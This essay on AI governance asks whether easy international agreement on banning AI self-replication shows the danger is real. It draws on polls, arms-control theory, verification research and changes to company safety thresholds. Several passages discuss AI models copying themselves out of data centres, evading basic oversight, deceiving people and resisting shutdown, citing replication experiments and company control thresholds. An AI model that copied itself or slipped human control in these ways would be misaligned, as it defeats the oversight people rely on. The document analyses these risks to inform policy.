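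Another group of experts mostly passed over self-replication, even though the criteria they were given ought to have favoured it. In December 2025, The Future Society held a closed meeting in London as part of the Athens Roundtable, and the organisers asked participants to consider political feasibility, measurement and clarity of definition. The Future Society's report mentions self-replication only once, as one of several things a deceptive system might attempt in order to preserve itself. Self-replication is not among the red lines the participants discussed or in the closing table of unacceptable risks.

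The participants discussed three other bans aimed at loss of control. One would stop AI systems from improving themselves or updating their own weights. Another would deny advanced models access to the hardware they run on and to large financial or cloud computing services. The third would forbid secret coordination between systems. The participants expected problems with these bans. AI already helps train other AI, so any threshold for self-improvement would look arbitrary. Governments and companies would probably invoke national security to get around the rules, and the United States and China would have to cooperate. A capable model might also persuade people to give it access the rules denied it.

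These experts may not have considered self-replication one of the most urgent problems, which would count against the idea that the ban won agreement because the danger is real. Or they may have thought that the ban on access already covered it, since a model with no access to its own hardware or to cloud services would have great difficulty copying itself. Many of them also warned that red lines could become symbolic unless someone could verify compliance. That applies to a ban on self-replication too, even if it is easy to agree on.

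### What pollsters have asked

If a behaviour is obviously unacceptable, people who know little about AI should reject it too. Pollsters have asked about AI that escapes, that people can't control or that dominates humans, but there appears to be no published poll about AI that copies itself.

A British survey comes closest. YouGov questioned 2,344 adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), which paraphrases the questions instead of quoting them, reports that 75% supported prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment, 63% supported prohibiting AI that could recursively self-improve, and 60% supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans. An AI that copied its weights to an outside server would be both breaking out and self-replicating, but the two are not the same.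 Support for the first ban was 12 to 15 points higher than for the other two, which fits the idea that people find containment easier to support than limits on ability. Even so, a clear majority supported banning smarter-than-human AI, which several large companies are openly trying to build.

American voters barely distinguished between the two. For AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), pollsters put three statements to 1,007 likely voters, recruited from online panels, in June 2026:

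| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 86% | 6% |
| The risk of losing control of AI is serious, and Congress should ensure it is addressed | 84% | 7% |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | 82% | 8% |

These results are much the same given the margin of error of 4.2 points, although the last statement would restrict companies far more than the first. Respondents could agree with any of the statements without giving anything up, and the pollsters didn't specify how the off switch would work. Voters showed a clearer preference when they had to choose between two policies: 66% chose mandatory safety standards, including guardrails against AI that evades human control, and 21% chose a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's.

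Public alarm may have helped make the red line on self-replication easy to agree on, but it cannot be the only reason. In these results, majorities also support limits on self-improvement and on smarter-than-human AI, and governments have not agreed on those.

Americans don't single out loss of control from their other worries about AI either. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults in September and October 2025 for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). It gave them a description of "superhuman AI" and asked whether each of six risks was a good or bad reason not to develop it. AI systems becoming impossible to control tied for first, with 66% calling it a good reason, but the lowest-ranked risk still got 61%. When the firm asked similar questions about AI at the level of human experts, the risk of systems improving without human permission came last, at 59%, just behind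 mass unemployment.

Fewer than half of the respondents knew that AI can already deceive people, and fewer still knew that it can act to avoid shutdown. Of those who did well on the firm's test of what AI can do, 77% thought that uncontrollable AI was a good reason not to develop superhuman systems, against 52% of those who did badly. This gives the danger explanation some support, since a fear that came only from films should not be more common among people who know more about AI. The support is limited because the test gave credit for knowing about deception and resistance to shutdown, which are themselves reasons to worry. People who described their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert were also among the most likely to favour unrestricted development.

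Worry about AI taking over is widespread but often mild. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69% of 1,509 American adults were concerned about "AI dominating humans" in the summer of 2025, but only 41% were very or extremely concerned. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* reports that when the research group Clearer Thinking had Americans rate 16 worries about AI, the highest rated were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, all of which involve people using AI to do harm. The public also objects strongly to many uses of AI that don't involve loss of control. In YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses poll results*, 81% were against AI giving instructions for making weapons, and 90% were against it generating "undressed" images of children. Self-replication is therefore only one of many obviously unacceptable things that governments might ban.

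### Less alarm in China

Chinese respondents seem less worried about uncontrolled AI. In July and September 2025, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy surveyed 2,000 adults in mainland China online for its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025). Respondents rated how threatening 17 security challenges were to the country. "Uncontrolled General Artificial Intelligence and Super Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Reality" came thirteenth, averaging 2.86 out of 5. About 30% rated the threat high or very high, and about 38% low or very low. Strategic competition with the United States came first, at 3.60. False information and manipulation of opinion online scored 3.21, and the use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields scored 3.05, so respondents were more concerned about what people might do with technology than about AI acting alone.

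Other surveys had similar results. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024, and 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm. According to another write-up of the survey, the students were most concerned about surveillance, followed by misinformation and then existential risk. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) draws on a 33-country survey from the summer of 2025, in which respondents rated the seriousness of "the dangers of artificial intelligence". Young adults in China were far less anxious than young Americans. Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) reports an Edelman survey in which 54% of people in China embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17% in the United States.

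None of these pollsters asked whether AI should be free to copy itself, and someone who thinks the danger is remote might still say no. But public alarm is a poor explanation for why Chinese officials took up the subject, because, judging by the Tsinghua survey, they seem to have given the danger more prominence than the Chinese public does. They included replication in their safety frameworks, and in a 2026 speech that MIRI quotes, President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control".

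### How the press covers replication

Press coverage gives a rough idea of how vivid self-replication is to people outside the field. When researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in December 2024 that two AI models had copied themselves, a Space.com article, Hughes's *AI can now replicate itself*, called it a milestone that had "experts terrified". The article quoted no experts except the researchers who did the study. It opened by saying that AI had crossed a "red line" and that models could "clone themselves", and explained only further down that the researchers had instructed the models to replicate.

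Some commenters brought up science fiction unprompted. One joked about welcoming "our new AI overlords", and another called *Terminator* great entertainment but just a story. Several were more worried about who would control the technology, and one pointed out that someone would have had to tell the AI to cause havoc. Editors write headlines to attract readers, and a few comments under one article are very weak evidence of what the public thinks. Still, a journalist can make self-replication frightening in a single line, which would be harder with power-seeking or hidden objectives because they need explaining first.

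Critics sometimes argue that apocalyptic warnings about AI distract people from the harm it is already doing. A 2025 study by Hoes and Gilardi found that people stayed aware of present problems even after reading such warnings, according to the University of Zurich. A politician can therefore probably warn about self-replicating AI without drawing attention away from scams or misinformation, which makes the subject slightly easier to raise.

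## What theory and earlier bans say about easy agreements

Political scientists and lawyers have long studied why states accept some limits and refuse others, mostly limits on weapons. They usually find that what a state would have to give up is a better predictor of whether it signs than how much harm the limit would prevent. If they are right, people who cite the easy agreement on self-replication as proof of danger are relying on weak evidence, but that doesn't mean the danger is imaginary.

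### Why "no gas" is easier to keep than "some gas"

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) describes informal experiments on how people reach agreement when they cannot talk freely. He asked 40 people to divide $100 with a partner they couldn't communicate with. Each wrote down a claim, and both got nothing if the claims added up to more than $100. Thirty-six claimed exactly $50. He asked others to imagine they were opposing commanders, each sending troops to hold a line on a map without knowing which line the other would choose. A river ran across the map, and 28 of the 45 players chose it. The rest drew 14 different lines among them.

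Schelling calls choices like these focal points, because they stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to settle on them. A focal point need not be fair or even sensible, but it has to differ in kind from the alternatives. A negotiator who retreats from demanding 60% to demanding 50% can hold firm there, but one who retreats to 49% looks likely to keep conceding.

Poison gas is Schelling's best-known example. The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War had it but did not use it against each other. A rule allowing "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, while "no gas" is, in his words, "simple and unambiguous". He thinks the same logic helped to keep atomic weapons out of the Korean War. Both sides could recognise a line between atomic weapons and all others, but no limit on the size of a bomb would have been obvious to both.

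The signed texts on replication object only to copying without human approval. That is closer to "no gas without warning", one of the complicated limits that Schelling contrasts with the simple "no gas", because someone has to establish who approved what before anyone can tell whether an AI system has crossed the line. A flat ban on copying looks more like "no gas", whereas a limit on power-seeking looks like "some gas". The flat ban would be a much better focal point and would fit Russell's wish for lines clear enough for software to detect a violation, but companies could hardly accept it because they routinely run many copies of a model at once.

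Focal points explain where states stop, but not why they keep to the limit once a war has begun. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* quotes Schelling at length, including on the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed gas. He wrote that the protocol gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose to, but that the threat of the enemy using gas in return enforced it. This part of the theory applies poorly to AI, because a government can't offer to prevent an accident in exchange for the enemy preventing one too, as it can with holding back gas.

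Schelling's account doesn't require gas to have been the worst weapon of the war. Bombs and shells killed far more people, but no rule about them was simple enough to hold. A focal point is the easiest place to stop, which may not be where the danger is greatest.

### What states give up and what they keep

In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), the legal scholar Sean Watts reviewed centuries of attempts to restrict weapons, from poison and the crossbow to cluster bombs. He identified six traits that seem to affect whether states accept a restriction: how effective the weapon is, how new it is, how widely armies have deployed it, whether ordinary military medicine can treat the wounds, how much it upsets the existing military order, and how bad its public reputation is.

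A weapon's effectiveness matters most to whether states will ban it. Watts found that states have rarely given up a truly effective weapon for humanitarian reasons, and he suspects that some celebrated bans owe as much to a weapon's ineffectiveness as to its cruelty. Gas and incendiary weapons both cause terrible suffering, and campaigners have tried to outlaw both. Gas can blow back on the troops who release it, takes time to work and did not decide the First World War, so states agreed to a partial ban and later a complete one. Flamethrowers and other incendiary weapons can reach defenders inside bunkers and caves, which few other weapons can do. The protocol that states agreed on them in 1980 protects civilians but still allows armies to use them against enemy soldiers.

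Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. They could kill more people than any other weapon, and Watts found them among the hardest to regulate. Even the prospect of human annihilation, he writes, has not persuaded the states that own them to accept specific limits under the law of war. The contrast between nuclear and chemical weapons is, according to CNAS's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the best illustration of when states want arms control. (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a think tank in Washington.)

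Most of Watts's traits suggest that self-replicating AI should be easy to regulate. No army is known to depend on it, no state has openly deployed it, and it has a bad reputation. The exception is disruptiveness, because attempts to ban weapons that threatened to overturn the military order, such as the crossbow, firearms and the submarine, nearly always failed. But those bans failed because somebody wanted to use the weapon, and no government has said it wants self-replicating AI. Watts also warns that politics, timing and personalities can outweigh all six traits.

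Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reduced the lists of Watts and another legal scholar, Rebecca Crootof, to two conditions. Arms control has to be desirable, which depends on how states weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness". It also has to be feasible, which depends on whether the limit is clear to states, whether they can comply with it and check on each other, and how many of them have to take part. Early limits on submarines and aerial bombing failed because they weren't feasible. Navies and air forces held back at first, but found that they couldn't follow the rules in a real war.

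Danger has a place in this theory. Scharre and Lamberth admit that most successful bans cover weapons that aren't particularly effective, but they reject the idea that states never limit a useful one. Still, the balance they describe makes it hard to infer danger from a ban. Suppose, as a simplification, that a state accepts a ban whenever the horror outweighs the military value. We can then infer that the state found a weapon horrifying if it gave up something very valuable, but only that it found the weapon at least slightly objectionable if it had no use for it.

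### Treaties that change little

States keep most of the treaties they sign, and some scholars in the 1990s concluded that enforcement hardly mattered. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, compared this reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to cut orchestra rehearsals. She attends concerts in her own district, which has already cut rehearsals by 75%, and in another that still funds them in full. She hears equally few wrong notes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that her district's orchestras have switched to easier music. Similarly, states may comply with treaties without much enforcement because those treaties require little of them.

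States also choose which agreements to make. Downs and his co-authors define the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow agreement requires little change, so states comply with it almost automatically, and their compliance doesn't show how they would behave under a demanding one.

They illustrate the link between depth and enforcement with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. Each country gains if both cut their tariffs, but gains more in the short run if it cheats while the other complies. As the agreed cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. With the numbers they chose, a threat to suspend cooperation for two periods can sustain a cut of 5%. A threat to end cooperation for good can sustain a cut of about 37%, the largest that can be sustained.

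Their examples include the arms treaties of the 1970s. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of American and Soviet land-based missile launchers. The United States wasn't building any at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had under construction. SALT II cut the number of launchers and bombers but allowed each side to increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%. The naval treaty the great powers signed in Washington in the early 1920s was much more ambitious, and signatories cheated on it. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers were about 20% larger than announced.

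The theory's weak point is that nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. Downs and his co-authors call their measure crude. They also accept that some deep agreements of the late Cold War, such as the one that eliminated a class of missiles in Europe, had little formal enforcement. But they suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system made these agreements look deeper than they were.

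By this measure, the existing texts on self-replication are shallow, which supports the explanation that agreement was easy because it required no sacrifice. A ban on the same behaviour would be very deep if it made developers prove their systems could not copy themselves.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom agree to inspections, even when they have nothing to hide, because inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also finds out where the guards stand and what condition the tanks are in.

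In their model, one state could arm in secret and another monitors it. A deal deters cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds before the next round, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race, and so the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the cheater would gain from new weapons compared with being punished, k is the cost of arming, and δ discounts future payoffs. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Better monitoring raises τ and makes the deal safer, so the formula implies a minimum level of openness.

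There is also a maximum level of openness. If the inspected state reveals too much, the other state may do better by using what it has learned to attack or to build up its own forces. A deal is possible only when the minimum openness it requires is below this maximum. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman tested this on three periods of arms competition that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces, because spies could count warships without anyone's permission. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even after it had given up its banned weapons programmes, because it expected the United States to use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.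 The United States was therefore never confident enough that the programmes had ended, and invaded in 2003.

Software is at the difficult end of this scale. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, because warships are large and look nothing like civilian goods. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes a related dilemma for states, which want to restrain military competition without restricting valuable civilian uses of the same technology. An AI model is a file that serves both military and civilian purposes, and it is often among its owner's most closely guarded secrets. Inspectors checking whether a foreign model can copy itself would want to test it, probably with its tools attached and its safeguards removed.

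In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) looked for ways around this problem. Secure hardware might let inspectors run agreed tests on a model without seeing its weights. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions soon, though perhaps not secure enough to withstand a determined government. They judged that the great majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. Physical access to data centres can often substitute for the missing technology, but Coe and Vaynman expect rivals to refuse that kind of access.

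Scher and Thiergart point out that many agreements on AI would require someone to monitor every running copy of a model. They say one of the more promising ways to do this is to keep the weights in a data centre and watch it closely. That would fail if the model could copy itself elsewhere. Governments might therefore want a ban on replication even if they thought the copies themselves fairly harmless, because they would need it to verify other agreements.

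### A worked example

When a state gives up nothing by signing a limit, its signature is weak evidence that the danger is grave. A simple calculation with invented figures illustrates this. Suppose we start at even odds that some danger is grave. States are very likely to sign a limit that requires no sacrifice from them, whether or not the danger is grave, and they are much more selective about limits that do require one.

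| Limit | Chance of signing if danger is grave | Chance of signing if it is not | Probability of grave danger after signing | Probability after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Costly | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

Suppose states consider 200 proposed limits, half of them on grave dangers. If the limits require states to give up nothing they want, they sign 95 of the 100 that address grave dangers and 90 of the 100 that don't. Of the 185 signed limits, 95 address grave dangers, or 51%, so knowing that a limit was signed raises the probability that it addresses a grave danger by about one percentage point. If all the limits require states to give up something they want, they sign 60 and 10 respectively, and 86% of the signed limits address grave dangers.

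The same sum protects the danger explanation from its critics. Someone who had good reason to think self-replication dangerous before Seoul has no reason to change their mind on learning that the ministers gave up nothing, because states sign free limits on grave dangers too. A free signature leaves everyone more or less where they started. (A refusal to sign a free limit would be more informative, but it would also be rare.)

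The 27 countries' endorsements of the Seoul statement would add up to stronger evidence for the danger explanation if each country had judged the matter independently. On the figures above, 27 independent signatures would raise the probability to 81%. But the countries signed a common text after a common negotiation, so there were far fewer than 27 independent judgements. The result also depends heavily on the made-up gap between 95% and 90%. If states that saw no grave danger would sign 94% of the time instead of 90%, even 27 independent signatures would raise the probability to only 57%.

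A stronger objection is that states could agree to any number of limits that require them to give up nothing, yet most are never proposed. The fact that scientists proposed this one is some evidence that they thought it mattered, though their wish for a clear and politically defensible line weakens that evidence. Their proposal is still probably better evidence of danger than governments' later willingness to accept it.

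### Blinding lasers and human cloning

If what states must give up matters more to them than the harm a ban would prevent, they should agree readily to limits that require little of them, even when the harm is fairly small, and fail to agree on demanding ones, even when the harm is great. Earlier bans mostly fit this pattern, but a few well-known cases can't settle the question.

People who want to ban a technology early favour the precedent of blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995 before anyone had used them in battle. Agreement was difficult at first. Watts recounts that Sweden proposed a ban during the talks that led to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms, but other states rejected it. States disagreed about whether blinding was worse than other wounds. They also used lasers to measure distances and mark targets,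 and feared that a ban would extend to these uses.

The drafters in 1995 solved the problem by banning only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, which let armies keep all other lasers. The US Army had at least ten laser weapons in development at the time, according to Human Rights Watch figures that Watts cites, but it seems to have meant them mainly for use against optical equipment. Other weapons could reach any target that a blinding laser could.

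Being blinded by a laser is terrible for the victim. One researcher who lost the sight of an eye in a laboratory accident heard a pop and saw blood fill his vision. But blinding lasers threatened individual soldiers, never whole societies. The injury was the same in 1980 as in 1995, but by 1995 the ban had been reworded so that armies gave up less, which suggests that this change made the difference. Expert meetings held by the Red Cross in between may also have contributed, because they documented the injuries in detail.

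The negotiations over human cloning show what happens when a ban that requires governments to give up something they want is attached to one that doesn't. In 2001, France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty against reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby genetically identical to an existing person. Hardly any government wanted to allow that. Cloned animals often die early or have severe defects, so the harm would have fallen mainly on the children, and many people also considered cloning a person an offence against human dignity.

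The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to cover cloned embryos for medical research as well. Countries such as Britain, China and South Korea refused because they would have lost a promising field of science. In 2003, a UN committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the question. The General Assembly gave up on a treaty and in March 2005 adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity", a phrase that each government can interpret as it likes.

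Almost everyone agreed on the ban that required them to give up nothing, but it still didn't become law because neither camp would pass it by itself. So the lack of a treaty doesn't prove that a ban would have required major sacrifices. The Beijing statement similarly combined self-improvement with copying, which the ministers in Seoul avoided doing.

### Autonomous weapons and nuclear decisions

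Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, under the same convention that produced the ban on blinding lasers. But *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (Keaten, 2026) reported in August that years of effort had produced no limits. Ahead of a conference in Geneva in November, the United Nations and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", although they had not confirmed that anyone had used such weapons in battle. Even they did not call for a complete ban.

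A ban on autonomous weapons would clearly deprive armies of something they want. Ukraine is short of soldiers and uses ground robots to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. It now wants to arm more of them. Other armies are investing in autonomy because they expect their rivals to. The potential harm is at least as grave as that of blinding lasers, since autonomous weapons could kill large numbers of civilians.

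Watts (2016) predicted this failure in *Autonomous weapons*. He applied his traits to these systems and concluded that states were unlikely to agree to a specific ban in the near future. One of his main reasons was uncertainty about how effective the systems would be. States don't like to give up a weapon that might prove decisive. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of military law at the University of Copenhagen, calls AI weapons "too diffuse to ban outright, too consequential to ignore".

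That should worry anyone who is relying on governments continuing to lose nothing by giving up self-replication. Autonomous weapons were also mostly hypothetical when the talks began. If a military programme found a use for software agents that spread by themselves, governments that now accept the red line might start to object to it.

The agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on nuclear decisions is the best example of countries limiting a grave danger without, as far as is known, giving anything up. When they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made this its policy in 2022, and China had announced no plan to let a machine decide. Both countries remained free to use AI in early warning, planning and almost everything else that leads up to the decision. They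 signed no treaty and arranged no inspections, and Russia, which has more nuclear warheads than either of them, took no part.

The presidents gave up little, but the harm they had in mind was nuclear war, which is plainly not a small danger. An easy agreement on self-replication could likewise be mistaken for a sign that the danger is small. The presidents' agreement is also the wrong evidence for how dangerous automated launch decisions are. We know from Hiroshima and from physics that nuclear war is terrible, and would know it without the agreement.

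In these cases, states' willingness to agree was linked much more closely to what they had to give up than to the harm at stake. The major military powers gave up blinding lasers, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Two presidents reached an agreement about nuclear war that required them to give up nothing, while talks on autonomous weapons, which would have required real concessions, stalled. The bans on landmines and cluster bombs are exceptions, and we could learn the most from them. Campaigners eventually persuaded many states to give up weapons their armies already owned by convincing them that the harm to civilians was intolerable. Even then, the United States, Russia and China, which had invested the most in these weapons, resisted a ban.

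### How shallow agreements deepen

A defender of the red line on self-replication can accept all this and reply that treaties have to start somewhere. The usual example is the protection of the ozone layer. In 1985, governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but did not require them to cut the chemicals damaging the layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they set an earlier deadline of 1996 for industrial countries. Every country eventually joined.

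Downs and his co-authors call the Montreal Protocol shallow. They cite economists who found that it mostly formalized cuts that polluters were already prepared to make, and note that most of the reductions came before countries had ratified it. If they are right, the ozone treaties strongly support the reply, because an agreement that at first required little became one of the most successful in environmental law.

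Several things besides good intentions made this possible. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 and soon traced it to CFCs, so governments could measure the harm and knew its cause. The protocol required expert panels to review the evidence at least every four years. It also let a two-thirds majority of its members tighten the limits on chemicals it already covered, and the new limits bound every member without another round of ratification. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, which gave those countries a reason to join. From 1990, a fund paid for developing countries to switch away from CFCs. Perhaps most important, chemical companies developed substitutes. A few firms made most of the world's CFCs, and once they had something else to sell, they had much less reason to oppose a ban.

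A treaty is deep, in the sense Downs and his co-authors use, only if it makes states do what they would not have done otherwise. As substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals became cheaper, countries could accept much stricter limits without giving up much more. The ozone treaties may have deepened partly because compliance became easier. Complying with a ban on self-replicating AI could become harder if AI agents become more capable and need tighter safeguards.

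Trade agreements deepened with less help from technology. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that broke the rules could veto the ruling against it, and members authorised sanctions only once. When governments negotiated much larger cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they set up the World Trade Organization and removed the veto. Downs and his co-authors doubt that countries would have accepted deeper commitments without stronger enforcement.

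Some shallow agreements never get that far. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, several powers renounced shells that spread poison gas, when none of them had yet used gas widely. They went on to use it on a huge scale in the First World War. The conference also produced a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, but when the ban came up for renewal in 1907, aircraft looked more useful, and France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify it. Governments eventually restored the agreement on gas, outlawing its use in 1925 and then its production and possession in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which added inspections. Trabucco credits strong institutions and an international taboo for the strength of that law.

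The red line on self-replication has only one of the things that helped the ozone treaties, and in a weak form. The *International AI Safety Report* gives governments a regular review of the evidence, much as the ozone panels did, but no government has to act on it. States have no vote by which they could turn a shared concern into a stricter limit, and they face no trade penalty for staying outside. The closest equivalent to a substitute for CFCs would be a capable AI agent that its developer could show was unable to copy itself, and nobody has yet built one that would meet Russell's standard of proof.

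## What the line would cost companies and armed forces

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each once treated self-replication as a reason to tighten security or stop work on a model, but by April 2025 all three had dropped or demoted it. This weakens the claim that a ban would restrict nothing anyone does, because companies seldom remove rules that don't constrain them. But the companies gave reasons for the changes, and their own rules probably required more of them than the ban that scientists signed in Beijing would.

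### How the company thresholds came and went

The company rules were capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a safety policy requires stronger precautions. A company may still build a model that crosses a threshold, but it must take those precautions.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) named misuse and "autonomy and replication" as two general sources of catastrophe. It planned to test models on simpler steps towards surviving and copying themselves in the real world. Each task would take a human expert two to eight hours, and a model would pass a task if it succeeded once in ten tries. A model that passed half the tasks would need a set of safeguards called ASL-3. Anthropic would have to protect the weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them, and hold back release until expert testers found no risk of catastrophe. If the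 safeguards weren't ready, it would pause training. The company expected these requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the threshold with a checkpoint based on ordinary software engineering tasks. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up its own preparations, but would no longer automatically apply the stronger safeguards. The description of the checkpoint mentioned replication only in brackets, as an example of other abilities that might deserve similar attention. Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold to have something in place while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that these abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not require ASL-3.

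Google DeepMind's threshold was closer to what people usually fear. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) defined "Autonomy level 1" as the ability of a model to acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain extra copies of itself on rented hardware. The company worried mainly that someone would misuse such a model, since a shortage of money or computers would no longer limit the harm. It aimed to implement the framework by early 2025, but the second version, published in February 2025, omitted the autonomy threshold.

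In a footnote to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind explained that a new section on AI systems that deliberately undermine human control covered most of the advanced risk. For misuse, the company's analysis suggested that a self-replicating model needed no special restrictions on release and only fairly modest security, the second-lowest of five levels on a scale devised by the think tank RAND.

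OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, placed a model that could survive and replicate in the wild at the highest risk level of its Model Autonomy category. OpenAI would not develop such a model further unless safeguards reduced the risk. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split the category. It made self-improvement one of three "Tracked Categories", which have thresholds and required safeguards, but made autonomous replication and adaptation a "Research Category", which has neither. The only response OpenAI listed for autonomous replication and adaptation was to promote it to a Tracked Category.

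OpenAI's reason was that it had not yet worked out well enough how replication would lead to severe harm. To track a risk, the company wanted a plausible route to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a test that closely followed that risk. The World Economic Forum group, by contrast, put self-replication first on its list of clear and measurable red lines. They can both be right, because it is fairly easy to tell whether a model has copied itself but much harder to estimate how much harm would follow.

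OpenAI's definition also left out replication that relied on abilities the company already tracked, such as hacking. A model that spread by breaking into other people's computers would mostly fall under the cybersecurity rules, so the demotion left a smaller gap than it might seem.

### What the policies say now

None of the 2026 policies from Anthropic and Google DeepMind has a threshold for replication. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and one concerns automated research. Replication appears only in the change history at the end.

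The closest thing to the line in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a threshold for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it can understand its circumstances and get around basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google DeepMind then has to assess the risk periodically and, if it finds the risk unacceptable, add safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning. The company notes that its measures to stop people stealing weights also help stop a model from exfiltrating itself. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new thresholds but criticised the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to anyone else.

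OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian law and the European Code of Practice. Unlike the Code, the framework doesn't list self-replication among the sources of loss of control, though it lists self-improvement twice, in slightly different words. This may be a drafting slip. The highest tier does cover a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", which sounds a lot like replication, but OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory.

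Chinese companies have published less. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, none of them Chinese. Zhipu had promised one in Seoul. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed joint commitments on topics such as testing and transparency, but these are much more general than a capability threshold. The most detailed Chinese framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, which wrote it with Concordia AI in 2025. The laboratory's researchers later tested models for self-replication as a separate risk, with a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable danger. Replication has therefore stayed more prominent there than in the American policies, though in the work of a research institute rather than a company competing to sell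 its best model.

### Did companies move the line because they were about to cross it?

The dates look bad for the companies. Anthropic removed its threshold at about the time it had expected the threshold to start constraining it, and Google DeepMind removed its own just as its framework was due to come into use. In December 2024, between the two decisions, researchers at Fudan University reported that models had copied themselves.

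However, we would expect the same dates if the companies had simply learned more. A company knows little about what an ability will mean in practice until its models come close to having it. Anthropic had also pointed out in 2023 that its tests assumed nobody would try to stop the model, which "limits the risk significantly". It still took on the expense of the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that a new model would help people make weapons. All three companies also kept or added thresholds for automated AI research, which is much closer to their core business than replication is.

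The innocent explanation is weakest at explaining why nobody set a higher threshold. If the original tests were too easy, Anthropic could have written harder ones. In 2023 it had even sketched a higher level, for a model that could replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it, but no later version of the policy adopted this. Perhaps the company thought its rules on sabotage would apply to such a model first, but sabotaging a company from within is a different ability from surviving outside it.

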